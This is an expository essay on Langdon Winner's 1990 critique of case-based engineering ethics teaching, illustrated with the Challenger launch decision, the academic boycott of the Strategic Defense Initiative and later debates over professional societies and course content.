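# Langdon Winner's "Engineering Ethics and Political Imagination" and the critique of dilemma-based ethics

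## What Winner argued in 1990

In his 1990 essay "Engineering Ethics and Political Imagination", the American political theorist Langdon Winner criticised how universities taught ethics to engineers. He thought the courses prepared students for sudden personal dilemmas but neglected the larger choices that determine which technologies a society builds. He argued that engineers also have a duty to help identify those choices and to face them together with other people.

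Winner came to engineering from political science. He took his degrees at Berkeley and became a professor at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, where many of his students were future engineers. In his history of the philosophy of technology, *In Search of Discourse Synthesis*, the philosopher Paul Durbin (2006) treats him as the field's leading radical critic outside Marxism. Durbin had also edited the book in which Winner's essay first appeared, *Broad and narrow interpretations of philosophy of technology* (1990), an official publication of the Society for Philosophy and Technology. In the same volume, Taft Broome's *Imagination for Engineering Ethicists* (1990) asked whether progress in engineering ethics had begun to stagnate. Broome gave Winner's response to that question as one of his reasons for writing.

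### Engineering ethics in the 1980s

Engineering ethics, the study and teaching of engineers' moral responsibilities, was still a young academic field in 1990. Professional societies had written codes of ethics for their members in the first half of the twentieth century. Whitbeck recounts in *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering* that philosophers and other humanities scholars joined much later, after a national project on philosophical ethics and engineering from 1978 to 1981. A memoir published by the Online Ethics Center (2025) describes engineers and philosophers organizing meetings through the 1970s and 1980s, and dates the field's permanent institutions in the United States only to the mid-2000s.

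Teachers used codes of ethics, moral theory and cases. *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics* (Lynch and Kline, 2000) reports that textbooks covered conflicts of interest, trade secrets, the right to dissent and public safety, and that the invented cases typically followed one engineer in one predicament. It cites two from trade magazines of 1980 and 1981. In one, Brenda is responsible for safety, and her supervisor tells her not to study an accident that falls within her job. In the other, Ed's boss tells him not to report a dump of cyanide.

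This approach can be called dilemma-based ethics. It teaches or reasons about ethics through cases in which one person must choose between conflicting duties, such as loyalty to an employer and the safety of the public. Many such cases lead up to whistleblowing, which means disclosing an employer's dangerous or wrongful conduct outside the normal chain of command or to the public. Kenneth Carper's commentary on one case, involving an engineer named Scott and Tom, who works for the same organisation, shows the sort of answer a student could expect. Carper says that if Tom ignores Scott's appeals, Scott should threaten to report Tom to his superior. If management backs Tom, Scott should be ready to go outside the organisation, and his code of ethics obliges him to do so when the employer is deliberately breaking regulations.

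The cases had some basis in engineering practice. *Teaching Engineering Ethics* (Pritchard, 1992) drew on interviews with more than 50 practising engineers, which lasted from one hour to more than five hours over two meetings. The field was also divided over whether to rely on individual heroism. Lynch and Kline describe a national conference in 1982 where Kenneth Alpern held that people entering the profession should be prepared for heroic resistance if duty required it, while the engineer and writer Samuel Florman thought that only government regulation, and never individual conscience, could be relied on to prevent disasters. Florman's position moves responsibility from the engineer to the state. Winner wanted to leave much of it with engineers but change what they were responsible for.

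### The argument of the essay

Before criticizing how American universities taught ethics to scientists and engineers, Winner wrote that their recent attempts to do so "deserve strong praise" because they broke with the idea that moral questions belong to humanists or to the elder statesmen of science. He hoped that a new generation would meet such questions early enough in their working lives for it to matter.

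Winner objected to what the courses left out. The central passage survives in the literature largely because later scholars quote it, including Joseph Herkert (2004) in *Microethics, Macroethics, and Professional Engineering Societies*. In it, Winner grants that leading a decent, honest and truthful life remains important, but he says ethical responsibility also involves "something much more than making wise choices when such choices suddenly ...". The word "suddenly" is central to the argument because a dilemma that seems sudden has a history that the person facing it did not see or did not think of as a moral matter. By the time the dilemma arrives, most of the options have gone.

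Ed's case takes as given that Ed works for this company, that the plant runs on a process that produces cyanide, and that someone has decided the product is worth making. Students have to say what Ed should do when his boss gives the order. They don't have to ask who chose the process, whether a different one was available, or whether the people living near the plant had any say. A class can discuss the case carefully and never reach those questions, because the case treats the employer, the project and its purpose as the setting for ethical decisions.

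Winner made a similar complaint about technical teaching twelve years later in *Design as an Arena of Choice* (2002). He described his unease at hearing colleagues ask students to design a comfortable chair out of corrugated cardboard. He conceded that a teacher needs problems that students can solve in a few months, and that world hunger is too large for a design studio. But he wanted the exercises to include questions about the purpose of the work, who stands to benefit and who stands to lose.

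In the positive half of his argument, Winner widens the engineer's duty. He says moral obligations must include "a willingness to engage others in the difficult work of ..." the crucial choices facing a technological society, and of working out how to confront them intelligently. Choices have to be defined before they can be made, so somebody has to notice that a matter which looks settled, or merely technical, could go differently. Engineers must also do this work with other people, so one who thought hard about the direction of technology but kept the conclusions private would not have met the obligation.

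Winner argued that this work requires political imagination, which he found missing from engineering ethics. The term means, roughly, the ability to see the direction of technology as open to choice and to deliberate about it with others. In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), he had already warned that the search for political consensus sometimes leads to "atrophy of the imagination" and that debates about technology use a very narrow range of concepts. The 2002 paper contrasts imagination with fatalism, the habit of saying "this is where the technology is headed" as if nobody were directing it.

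The essay's notes indicate which examples Winner had in mind, but how he used them must partly be inferred. Directly after a note on the case method, he cites David Noble's *America by Design*, a history of science, technology and the rise of corporate capitalism. This placement suggests a point about employers, probably that American engineers adopted the purposes of the corporations in which their profession grew up. In the next note, Winner writes that Max Weber explores "a similar issue" in "Science as a Vocation". Weber argued in that lecture that science cannot tell people what to live for, so the issue may well be the gap between technical skill and a view of what it should serve. Winner then cites Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul, who both wrote about modern technology as a system that had outgrown human purposes.

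Later notes concern public controversies of the 1980s. Several are about nuclear weapons and the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme known as Star Wars. In one, Winner introduces a book against the programme as "an exception", presumably to a lack of public criticism he had just described. Another note cites a book on how the United States could regain its competitiveness, a goal then used to justify a great many technical projects. The last work in the notes is *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides. If Winner meant Carson as a model, the choice suits his argument well. Most people regarded pesticide use as a matter for chemists and farmers, and Carson made the public see it as something to decide about, without an improper order from a supervisor to prompt her.

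### Why technology counts as a political matter

Winner's argument depends on the premise that technical choices are political, which many engineers would have doubted in 1990. He had defended that premise ten years earlier in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, an essay in the winter 1980 issue of *Daedalus*, titled *Modern Technology*. He proposed that people can judge machines and technical systems by the ways they embody power and authority, as well as by their efficiency and environmental side effects. Hideto Nakajima (2008), in *Engineers' Ethics or Engineering Ethics?*, sets out the two forms this takes. Sometimes the design of a device settles a dispute in a community. In other cases a technology requires, or at least fits very closely with, a particular kind of political relationship.

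Winner's famous example of a design that settles a dispute was a set of road bridges on Long Island, New York, that were too low for buses to pass beneath. This made it harder for people without cars, many of them poor or black, to reach a public beach. Winner believed that the planner Robert Moses had intended this. The sociologist Bernward Joerges questioned the story in 1999, and the example is no longer reliable evidence of Moses's motives.

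Nuclear power illustrates the other form, and it suits the later essay better because its political effects don't depend on anyone acting wrongly. In the title essay of the 1986 book, Winner called the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, near his home town, a prime example of an inherently political technology. In a passage that Durbin quotes, he wrote that its workings "require authoritarian management and extremely tight security". The materials are dangerous and worth stealing, so someone must guard them, screen the staff and watch for intruders. Winner concluded that a society living with nuclear power becomes more heavily policed. An engineer at such a plant could report every cracked weld and refuse every bribe without changing that consequence, because it follows from the plant working as intended. To affect it, the engineer would have had to take part in the decision about whether to build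 the plant.

"Techne and Politeia", a companion essay that Winner reprinted in the same book, explains how people stopped seeing such decisions as political. Winner cites it in the notes to the 1990 essay. In Nakajima's summary, Plato compared statecraft with practical arts such as building, weaving and shipbuilding. Rousseau likened the lawgiver to an engineer who invents a machine. Thomas Jefferson feared that manufacturing would turn independent citizens into dependants, and advised Americans to leave it to Europe. In the 1830s some Americans still wanted industry to develop in keeping with republican ideals, but such arguments faded from the 1840s. Durbin reports that Winner quotes a writer in *Scientific American* who, in 1896, dismissed the older political worries as "empty speculative philosophy".

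Winner argues that industrial society acquired what amounts to a constitution that nobody had debated. Communication technology made it easier for a few centres to control many people, and organisations grew to the size that suited the machinery. Efficiency favoured hierarchy, which crowded out other ways of living and working, and the resulting organisations came to dominate the political bodies that were supposed to govern them. According to Durbin, Winner thought that appeals to technical necessity hid these effects, as when managers said there was no other way to set up the machinery. An ethics case that takes the machinery as given leaves that claim unchallenged.

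Historians have objected that this account gives machines too much power. Nakajima cites the historian Merritt Roe Smith, who classed Winner among the technological determinists, and contrasts Winner's view with a study by Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker in which social preferences, including a concern for safety, shaped the modern bicycle. Winner had anticipated part of this objection in 1980, when he described the theory that society shapes technology as an antidote to "naive technological determinism". The 1990 argument depends on a moderate position, that some technical choices have lasting effects on power and that alternatives exist while people are making them. A duty to deliberate about technology would be pointless if technology followed its own course whatever anyone did, and there would be much less to deliberate about if it had no political effects of its own. Nakajima's conclusion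 that each view holds for some aspects of technology is compatible with this position.

### A duty without a forum

In the 1990 passage, Winner tells engineers to engage others but does not say where. He took up that difficulty two years later in "Citizen Virtues in a Technological Order". He argued that neither ancient nor modern culture had brought technology and politics together, because the ancients looked down on manual work and the moderns assigned technology to the private sphere and trusted progress to take care of the rest. Disputes over technology policy therefore tend to repeat the same arguments without resolution. The Frailest Thing's *Technology, Moral Discourse, and Political Communities*, a blog essay that quotes the article at length, reproduces one of his examples, in which each side has a respectable argument that gives the other no reason to change its position. One side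 favours rapid automation of offices and factories because international competition requires lower costs, and holds that this brings the greatest good to the greatest number even though it eliminates jobs. The other side rejects automation that strips work of skill, because an economy's strength lies in skills that one generation passes to the next.

Winner borrowed this picture from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that modern moral debate is interminable because the parties no longer share the traditions and practices that would give their arguments common ground. Winner applied it to politics, writing that "modern politics simply does not provide appropriate roles and institutions" for defining the common good in technology policy. He saw this as the trouble, rather than a shortage of good arguments and theories.

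Winner was also suspicious of the word "we" in writing on the ethics of technology. He observed that authors announce what "we" must decide as though a moral community were ready to decide it, and he admitted to doing this himself. *Token Ethicists and Non-existent Moral Communities* (The Frailest Thing, 2019) quotes him as saying that the first task is to ask which moral communities will make the crucial judgments and act on them. He regarded this as a question for political philosophy rather than for an ethics of individual conduct. The point applies to his own 1990 essay, which speaks of "our moral obligations", because an engineer could accept the duty in full and still find nobody to carry it out with.

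Winner's claim that no forum exists is too strong if taken literally. Legislatures, courts and regulators regularly make decisions about technology, and the political scientist Patrick Hamlett, whose framework Durbin summarises, counted them among the arenas of technological decision-making in the United States. But Hamlett ranked corporate managers first in importance, which partly supports Winner. The claim is more plausible in a narrower form. A regulator may ask whether a reactor is safe or a merger lawful, but has much less standing to ask whether either serves the common good.

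MacIntyre's diagnosis raises a harder problem, because people who share no moral ground would bring their disagreement into any new institution. One reply is that people in political bodies have always voted and bargained their way to decisions while disagreeing about first principles. Winner could have a workable forum on those terms, but he would have to give up the hope of a shared view of the good.

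### Three claims that are easily merged

Readers can take three claims from the essay: that cases are a poor way to teach ethics, that individual duty is too narrow a subject for engineering ethics, and that technology needs democratic control. Each requires different evidence, and a person can accept any one while doubting the others.

The essay offers little support for a sweeping verdict against cases as a teaching tool. Herkert describes its target as an "over-emphasis" on case studies of individual dilemmas, and Winner refers readers in his notes to a defence of the case method published by Harvard Business School Press. A case can also be about a collective decision. For example, a teacher could ask students to play a utility, a town council and a fishing community deciding whether to accept a reactor. *Towards a Social Ethics of Technology*, a later paper with similar sympathies, treats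 case studies as valuable but says that studying only individual behaviour leaves a "one-shoe problem", because students also need to examine how people decide things collectively. A philosophical essay cannot establish that cases teach badly, because that would require comparing what students learn from them with what they learn in some other way.

Winner argues directly that individual duty is too narrow. The key passage adds to the familiar obligations without withdrawing any, so Ed must still report the cyanide. Herkert notes that the ethicist John Ladd had made a similar criticism in 1980. Herkert draws the same boundary between microethics, which covers questions about individuals and relations inside the profession, and macroethics, which covers collective responsibility and social decisions. Winner's argument is weakest where it moves from citizens to engineers. Everyone in a democracy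 arguably has some duty to think about the direction of technology, and Winner gives no reason in the passage why engineers should bear more of it than nurses or accountants. The most natural reason is that engineers often know of the alternatives before anyone else does, while changing course is still easy.

In the 1990 essay, Winner takes the premise of democratic control from his other work. He asks engineers to engage "others" without saying who they are. A committee of senior engineers meeting in private could satisfy that wording, but it would hardly satisfy Winner, who had spent the previous decade arguing that technical systems are often authoritarian in ways they need not be. Even those earlier arguments do not force the democratic conclusion. Nakajima starts from "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" and "Techne and Politeia", makes no use of the 1990 essay, and also concludes that engineering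 ethics must ask which artifacts people should make. But he leaves engineers to think about that question and proposes no public body to which they would answer.

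## Two cases from the 1980s: the Challenger launch and the Star Wars boycott

Two American controversies of the 1980s show what a dilemma captures and leaves out. The first is the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which became the best-known disaster in engineering ethics courses. The second is the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars, which thousands of academics refused to work on. Winner's notes cite works on Star Wars but none on Challenger, and nothing confirms that he discussed the shuttle. The shuttle case is still a fair test of his critique, because many teachers presented it as the kind of sudden dilemma he complained about.

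### Challenger as ethics classes tell it

Seven astronauts died on 28 January 1986 when Challenger broke apart soon after launch. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA by teleconference not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, argued that cold weather made the seals less reliable.

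Lynch and Kline retell the version of what happened next that engineers know. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled" at the recommendation. Larry Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's people left the call to confer. Of the four managers who took part, only Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, still seemed to oppose launching. His superior, Jerry Mason, told him to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Lund gave way, and NASA launched the next morning.

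Textbooks concluded from this that engineers should keep thinking like engineers, not managers. One blamed the arrogance of managers, who had changed the rule from flying only if the shuttle was shown to be safe to flying unless it was shown to be unsafe. Another distinguished engineering decisions from management decisions and argued that managers must not override engineers where public safety is at stake.

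This framing is partly right. Boisjoly had to contradict his company's customer, and Lund had a choice. Larry Sayer, a Thiokol colleague, recalled that Lund turned to the engineers who had assembled the data, apparently hoping for help, and that no one said anything. If an ethics course had led one more of them to speak, the outcome might have been different.

### Vaughan's account

The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed the familiar story in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the book on which Lynch and Kline build their argument. She found no clear division between engineers and managers, since everyone on the teleconference had trained and worked as an engineer. When Thiokol's engineers disagreed, the company customarily had experienced managers weigh both sides and decide. Mason's remark about hats started that procedure. NASA questioned its contractors' recommendations whether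 they were for or against launching. Boisjoly believed that the burden of proof had shifted, but the difference was that Thiokol was now advising against a launch.

The engineers' evidence also looked weak by the standards they normally applied. The second most serious gas leak had occurred on the warmest launch, at 75 degrees, so the data showed no correlation between cold and damage. But the engineers had compared only flights with O-ring problems. After the accident, analysts added the trouble-free flights and found that every launch below 63 degrees had had O-ring problems. More courage would not have corrected the omission, which Vaughan traced to assumptions the team had formed on earlier flights and other scholars blamed on poor training in trend analysis.

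Vaughan called the longer process the normalization of deviance. Over several years the booster team found damage it had not expected, studied it, judged the risk acceptable and approved further flights. Each approval became a precedent for the next. The team had followed NASA's rules, though its decisions later looked like rule-breaking. By January 1986 the engineers who had changed their minds were arguing against their own earlier judgments.

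Letting any worried engineer stop a launch would also have been unworkable. Hans Mark, a former deputy director of NASA, took part in twelve shuttle launch decisions and reported that some engineers had opposed the launch every time. Lynch and Kline conclude that an engineer who called the newspapers each time would soon have been ignored. The classroom version of the Challenger case leaves out this difficulty because students already know which warning turned out to be right.

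Lynch and Kline therefore want students to learn to notice precedents, gradual changes and over-reliance on numbers long before anyone faces a crisis. They would rewrite the short invented cases. In a typical one, an engineer named Jay believes that catalyst A is better than catalyst B, although tests favour B, and his boss orders him to work the calculations backwards to support A. Students are supposed to choose from a list of responses, but most devise their own. Lynch and Kline would encourage this by adding the laboratory's history, its informal routines and the pressure on the boss, and by having students take turns in each role.

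Lynch and Kline would also change how teachers handle real disasters. In 1974 a DC-10 airliner lost a cargo door after leaving Paris and crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Classes tend to focus on Dan Applegate, an engineer at the subcontractor Convair, whose managers rejected his memo calling for a redesign. Lynch and Kline would have students also study the contract, which made Convair responsible for later design changes and so gave its managers a reason to keep quiet. Students would also consider the inspectors who worked for the manufacturers they inspected, and a Turkish airline that received its safety instructions in English.

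Vaughan doubted that reforms to an organisation could reliably prevent the next mistake. Lynch and Kline are more hopeful, because they think engineers who understand how habits form in their workplace can change them. Swierstra and Jelsma (2006), in *Responsibility without moralism*, expect less of the individual. They set out the conditions for holding a person responsible, according to ethics and common sense, and conclude that modern technological research seldom meets them. The engineers they interviewed usually felt they had little power to act and passed social responsibility on to others. In the project Swierstra and Jelsma studied, a change in structural conditions such as the funding rules encouraged engineers to take wider public concerns into account. Whoever sets the funding rules is therefore partly responsible for how well engineers can meet their duties.

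Vaughan's account shifts attention from the person to the organisation but still stops short of Winner's political question. If NASA had caught the O-ring problem in time, it would have gone on flying the same shuttle for the same purposes. The larger choices, made years earlier, were to build the shuttle for about half the cost first proposed, which some scholars think contributed to the disaster, and to promote it as routine transport, which Vaughan herself criticised. Lynch and Kline mostly take those choices as given. They observe that the shuttle was inherently risky, and that anyone who decides to develop it must expect engineers to identify many potential disasters. Winner is concerned with who makes that decision and with whom they discuss it.

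### Parnas resigns from the Star Wars panel

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, known as Star Wars, began formally in January 1984 and paid for research on lasers, particle beams, interceptors and the software to control them. Programme officials told the Senate that the system might need as many as 2,000 shuttle launches, which would take 125 years at the 16 launches a year NASA hoped to reach. But people could object to Star Wars without finding a faulty part or an improper order, because they disagreed about whether the United States should want such a system at all.

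David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for years on software for military aircraft, entered the dispute through a situation that resembles a textbook dilemma. In May 1985 the SDI Organization, the Pentagon office in charge, invited him to join a panel on battle-management computing. Parnas (1988) says in *SDI* that the job paid $1,000 a day. He resigned on 28 June and submitted eight short essays explaining why nobody could trust the software.

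In the essays collected as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) bases his argument on the peculiar conditions of a nuclear war. The programmers would have to make assumptions about missiles and decoys that the enemy could change on the day of the attack. They could never test the whole system under realistic conditions. Military software normally becomes reliable through repairs in the field, and Parnas mentions programmers flown by helicopter to Navy ships, but they could not repair this system during a battle. He concludes that even if the system worked, nobody could be confident beforehand that it would.

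Other experts disagreed. In a draft letter of July 1985, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1985) wrote that critics of the software were "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI. In *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986), the Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, presented the computing problem as one that engineers could solve.

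Parnas insisted in 1985 that his conclusions were not political and that he had no general objection to weapons research. This made him hard to dismiss as a peace campaigner, but it also meant that his essays would have given no reason against building the shield if someone had found a way to write trustworthy software, even though a country could still have had good reasons to refuse it.

### The pledge and its critics

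Faculty and junior researchers at Cornell and the University of Illinois made the wider case in the Pledge of Non-Participation, which they launched in 1985. Thomsen (2018) reprints the text in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*. The signatories said no defence could reliably protect the American population, and that a partial one would provoke the Soviet Union into building more missiles and endanger arms control treaties. They also feared the programme would bring secrecy into universities, because officials conceded that any successful unclassified project might become classified.

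The signatories' most distinctive reason for refusing the money was the political effect of taking it. They argued that even if a physicist who opposed Star Wars took a grant for harmless basic research, it would lend the university's name to the programme while its managers were seeking support in Congress. The Cornell physicist David Mermin told Physics Today in July 1985 that no disclaimer could cancel the "implicit scientific endorsement" in each application. Ed's cyanide case cannot raise this concern about the combined effect of many small and blameless acts, because the harm in it comes from one act at one company.

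The campaign spread quickly. The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) reported support on more than 40 campuses by October, with majorities of the physics faculty at 12 of them. By May 1986, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments. One organiser at Princeton said in *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* that turning down the money would probably hurt individual researchers.

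Critics thought the signatories had chosen the wrong target. John Hughes, a former State Department official, wrote in *Against research?* in The Christian Science Monitor that he could understand refusing to build a killer weapon, but this was only research on a system that might protect cities. A later president would decide whether to deploy it. Some scientists who supported SDI added that defending people was morally better than threatening retaliation. The signatories' answer to Hughes's point about timing was that spending on research builds political support before the deployment decision. But many of their colleagues, like Hughes, saw research as separate from building the system. In a survey of 549 American physicists, 54% called SDI a step in the wrong direction and 29% disagreed, yet 77% favoured basic laboratory research on it.

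Jack Ruina, who had deep doubts about SDI himself, raised a different objection. He warned in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* that academics depend on one another's professional judgment, and that pressing colleagues to refuse money for political reasons would damage it. Siekevitz replied in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom* that the funding was already the product of politics in the administration and Congress. He was right about that. In 1985 Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, had told senators that he had little interest in funding researchers who publicly rejected the department's aims. But pressure from colleagues can still do harm, especially to a junior researcher whose professors have all signed.

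### Did refusal change the programme?

Congress never gave the programme as much money as the administration wanted. The figures below are combined totals for the Defense and Energy Departments, taken from Physics Today's January 1987 report *SDI*.

| Fiscal year | Planned for missile defence before Reagan's speech ($ million) | Requested for SDI ($ million) | Appropriated by Congress ($ million) |
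|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1,737 | 2,001 | 1,621 |
| 1986 | 2,097 | 4,010 | 3,109 |
| 1987 | 2,546 | 5,406 | 3,530 |

Spending more than doubled in two years, so nobody had stopped the programme. But by 1987 Congress was granting about 65% of the money requested. That was only about $1 billion more than the Pentagon had planned to seek for missile defence before Star Wars existed. Because of the cuts, managers shelved space-based lasers and scaled back work on electromagnetic guns.

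The boycott probably did little to limit the programme's supply of researchers. The SDI Organization received about three thousand inquiries after it began recruiting academics in spring 1985. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to the programme's director, said that very little of the work was basic research and that only a small share of the technical community had signed the boycott pledge.

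Any larger effect must have come through Congress, which the signatories had said they hoped to persuade. In May 1986, 49 senators wrote a letter complaining that SDI's budget had grown faster than its technology. Scribner, in *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*, attributed Congress's cuts to the programme's declining technical credibility and to anger at the administration's reinterpretation of the 1972 Antiballistic Missile Treaty. Both concerns resemble reasons in the pledge, but this does not prove that the pledge persuaded anyone, since budget pressure and other scientific criticism also pushed Congress towards cuts. Scientists helped to make doubt about SDI respectable, but the subtitle of an article on the boycott in the magazine Science for the People (1988), "How scientists are stopping SDI", claims more than the evidence supports.

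Personal conscience and politics mostly reinforced each other in this case. Parnas's resignation brought him press attention, and *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) reports that he told a congressional committee that December that the country could not trust the software. By 1987 he had dropped his reluctance to talk politics. In an interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), he urged people to change defence policy by electing different representatives. He also described scientists who knew that Reagan's shield was unreal but told him it was good for their laboratory, and officers who left the question of what served peace to some higher authority. Winner wanted engineering ethics to challenge these habits.

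Scientists at government and industrial laboratories had more need of politics because they were less free to refuse SDI funding. Few of them controlled where their money came from, and for some, signing a pledge would have meant promising to resign. Instead, they wrote a letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. Their situation fits Swierstra and Jelsma's point about the conditions for individual responsibility, and their letter suggests that people who lack those conditions can still act together as citizens.

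Acting on conscience can also make people less likely to act politically. Parnas warned in the same interview that many people feel they have accomplished something after a symbolic gesture, and relax. A professor who signed the pledge and then lost interest would have stayed out of the program without affecting the decision about it.

The case also raises a difficulty for Winner, because engineers who engaged the public in defining the choice might have lost the argument. Polls in 1985 suggested that a slight majority of Americans liked the idea of Star Wars, and 58% of respondents said in a November survey that it could work. Winner's duty would still have made sense, since it concerns taking part in the decision, but fulfilling it doesn't ensure that the decision will be a good one.

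Engineering ethics did address the controversy, though a reader of Winner might suppose otherwise. In 1987 a journal of the American Society of Civil Engineers published *Engineers, Ethics, and Nuclear Weapons*, which made a case against SDI, appealed to the society's code of ethics and urged engineers to help the public interpret the issue. Teachers later used the controversy in class. Bowyer (2002) describes a computing course module built on the Star Wars software debate and Parnas's resignation. Thomsen, in his exercise, gives students the pledge and two other statements from the period and asks under what conditions a scientist could properly sign each one. He tells instructors that a class that spends its time on whether SDI was feasible has missed the point. His students consider whether engineers have a duty to speak in public, and he notes that for most engineers the programme arguably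 lay outside their "professional duties". But students could complete the exercise without discussing whether the United States should have built the shield, or who should have decided.

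## How engineering ethics teaching responded

At the end of his 1990 essay, Winner wrote that any attempt to teach engineering ethics that did not lead to continuing involvement in public life was "not just a failure, but a betrayal as well". The debate that followed was mostly about course content, which is easier to change than what graduates go on to do.

Broome, a civil engineer at Howard University, replied to both Winner and Steven Goldman in the same volume. His notes cite a book on environmental ethics for engineers, a Senate document on an agreement governing the Moon, and an article that treated nuclear power as a social experiment after the Chernobyl accident. These subjects are far removed from Ed and the cyanide, which suggests that Broome also wanted engineering ethics to look beyond the workplace dilemma. He later led the effort behind a 2006 meeting at MIT that started a series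 of conferences on the philosophy of engineering. The philosopher Michael Davis, who attended, describes the meeting in his book *Engineering as a Global Profession* (2021).

### Professional societies as the missing forum

Many later readers learned of Winner's criticism through Herkert, who quoted it to justify giving macroethics more attention. John Ladd had borrowed the prefixes "micro" and "macro" from economics in 1980. Herkert's examples of microethics include safety and bribery, and his examples of macroethics include sustainable development and product liability. Safety and liability can concern the same accident, such as a ladder breaking. How much weight the ladder must bear is a microethical question for the engineer who decides it, while the law on who pays when it breaks raises a macroethical question because no engineer sets that law alone.

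In 2001 Herkert proposed that professional societies connect the two levels. A society could support members who risk their jobs by following its code of ethics. It could also take public positions on policy questions that affect the whole profession. With thousands of members, it might provide the forum that engineers lacked for carrying out the duty Winner described.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a good test of the proposal because it was reputed to be one of the most progressive societies on ethics. Its 1990 code commits members to supporting colleagues who follow it. In 1995, after pressure from members, IEEE formed an Ethics Committee, which opened a hotline the next year. Callers reported falsified quality tests, violations of intellectual property rights, and design flaws that could endanger the public. The committee referred some cases to IEEE's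 Member Conduct Committee, which could recommend support for members who had suffered retaliation.

The board's Executive Committee suspended the hotline in 1997, after less than a year. In 1998 it rejected and suppressed a report by its own task force that recommended reopening the hotline. IEEE changed its by-laws that year to stop the Ethics Committee from advising individuals. The ban remained when IEEE merged the two committees in 2001, although the code still promised support.

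Opponents of the hotline worried about legal liability and about having to mediate between members and their employers. Herkert believes that corporate influence mattered too. Many leaders of engineering societies have moved from technical work into management, and companies often pay for their employees to take part in them. Herkert relies heavily on the engineer Stephen Unger, whose article on the affair was called "The Assault on IEEE Ethics Support", so his account may understate the opponents' case. But fear of lawsuits is a better explanation for closing a hotline than for suppressing a report.

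Herkert found the societies more willing to speak on policy. Several took up sustainable development after the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro. In their early statements, they balanced economic growth against environmental protection and largely ignored whether the benefits and risks would be shared fairly. One founder of an international engineering partnership presented engineers as the best judges of all the knowledge the problem required. By 2002 a group of American societies was calling for solutions that were "environmentally and socially sustainable".

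Herkert suggests that societies find policy easier because they can act together, which helps to offset corporate pressure. A simpler reason is that a general statement carries little risk for a society, while a hotline can bring it into conflict with a particular member's employer. Winner wanted engineers to work out with other people what the choices are, but publishing an agreed position only tells the public what engineers think.

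### Widening a classroom case

Teachers could also change the cases. Louis Bucciarelli, an engineer at MIT, rewrote an exercise about an Airbus autopilot to put the engineer back in a team. Students can then consider how colleagues share information and settle disagreements.

Richard Devon takes a similar approach to real disasters in *Towards a Social Ethics of Technology*. One of his examples is the 1981 walkway collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, where nobody checked a faulty design change. The original design had also been very hard to build, largely because nobody had consulted the construction engineers at the start. Devon attributes many of the standard disasters to poor project management, a subject he could hardly find in engineering ethics textbooks.

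These changes broaden ethics to the organisation, but a well-run organisation can still pursue a purpose that people outside it reject. Brumsen and Roeser's *Ethics and Engineering* (2004) describes a proposal by Yannick Julliard that companies adopt procedures, modelled on industrial quality management, to make everyone in the firm act in line with the needs of society. Someone would still have to decide what society needs, and if the firm did, the public would have no more say than before.

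Eddie Conlon and Henk Zandvoort raised this political question in their analysis of "Trees", an exercise about widening a road. Drivers have a claim to a safer road, and other residents have a claim to the trees beside it. One engineer lacks the authority to settle whose rights prevail, and so does a larger engineering team, however well its members communicate. The decision needs a body that answers to both groups, and students who discuss the exercise in these terms have to ask what that body should be and how it should hear the people affected.

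### Davis's defence of the courses

Davis, who taught engineering ethics at the Illinois Institute of Technology, doubted that the courses were as narrow as their critics said. In *Engineering Ethics, Individuals, and Organizations* (2006), he listed six subjects that critics wanted more of, including organisations' culture, legal environment and political environment. He agreed that all six belonged in a course, but he saw little reason to think that teachers left them out and no agreed way to tell how much coverage was enough.

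In the version of this essay in his 2021 book, Davis explains that an outsider might misjudge a course from its reading list, because class discussion of a half-page case may bring in a good deal of history, law and sociology. He also complains that Lynch and Kline do not say what a teacher should drop to make room for more about organisational culture. In 2001 he spent more than an hour with two critics at Delft University of Technology and concluded that their course differed in no important way from his own. They were sure he was wrong, but neither side could prove its view. The Delft course materials were in Dutch, so Davis had to rely on the critics' description.

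Davis puts the burden of proof on those who want to change an established practice. That is reasonable, but he relies mainly on what he knows about his own courses and those of his acquaintances. This evidence might show that good courses exist, but not what most students are taught.

Davis has a stronger reason for keeping individual decisions at the centre. An engineer with a problem that arose "at 10:17 this morning" may have hours or minutes to act and cannot wait for social reform. Davis also worries that explaining decisions by social forces can excuse the people who made them, a complaint he makes about Vaughan's account of Challenger. Winner could accept both points.

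In *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces* (2010), Davis develops the point about excuses by answering seven arguments that technology or organisations relieve engineers of responsibility. He denies that responsibility strictly requires choice or foreknowledge, two of the conditions that Swierstra and Jelsma discuss. For example, a careful driver who hits a cat that runs out from between parked cars is not at fault, but should still stop and see whether they can help.

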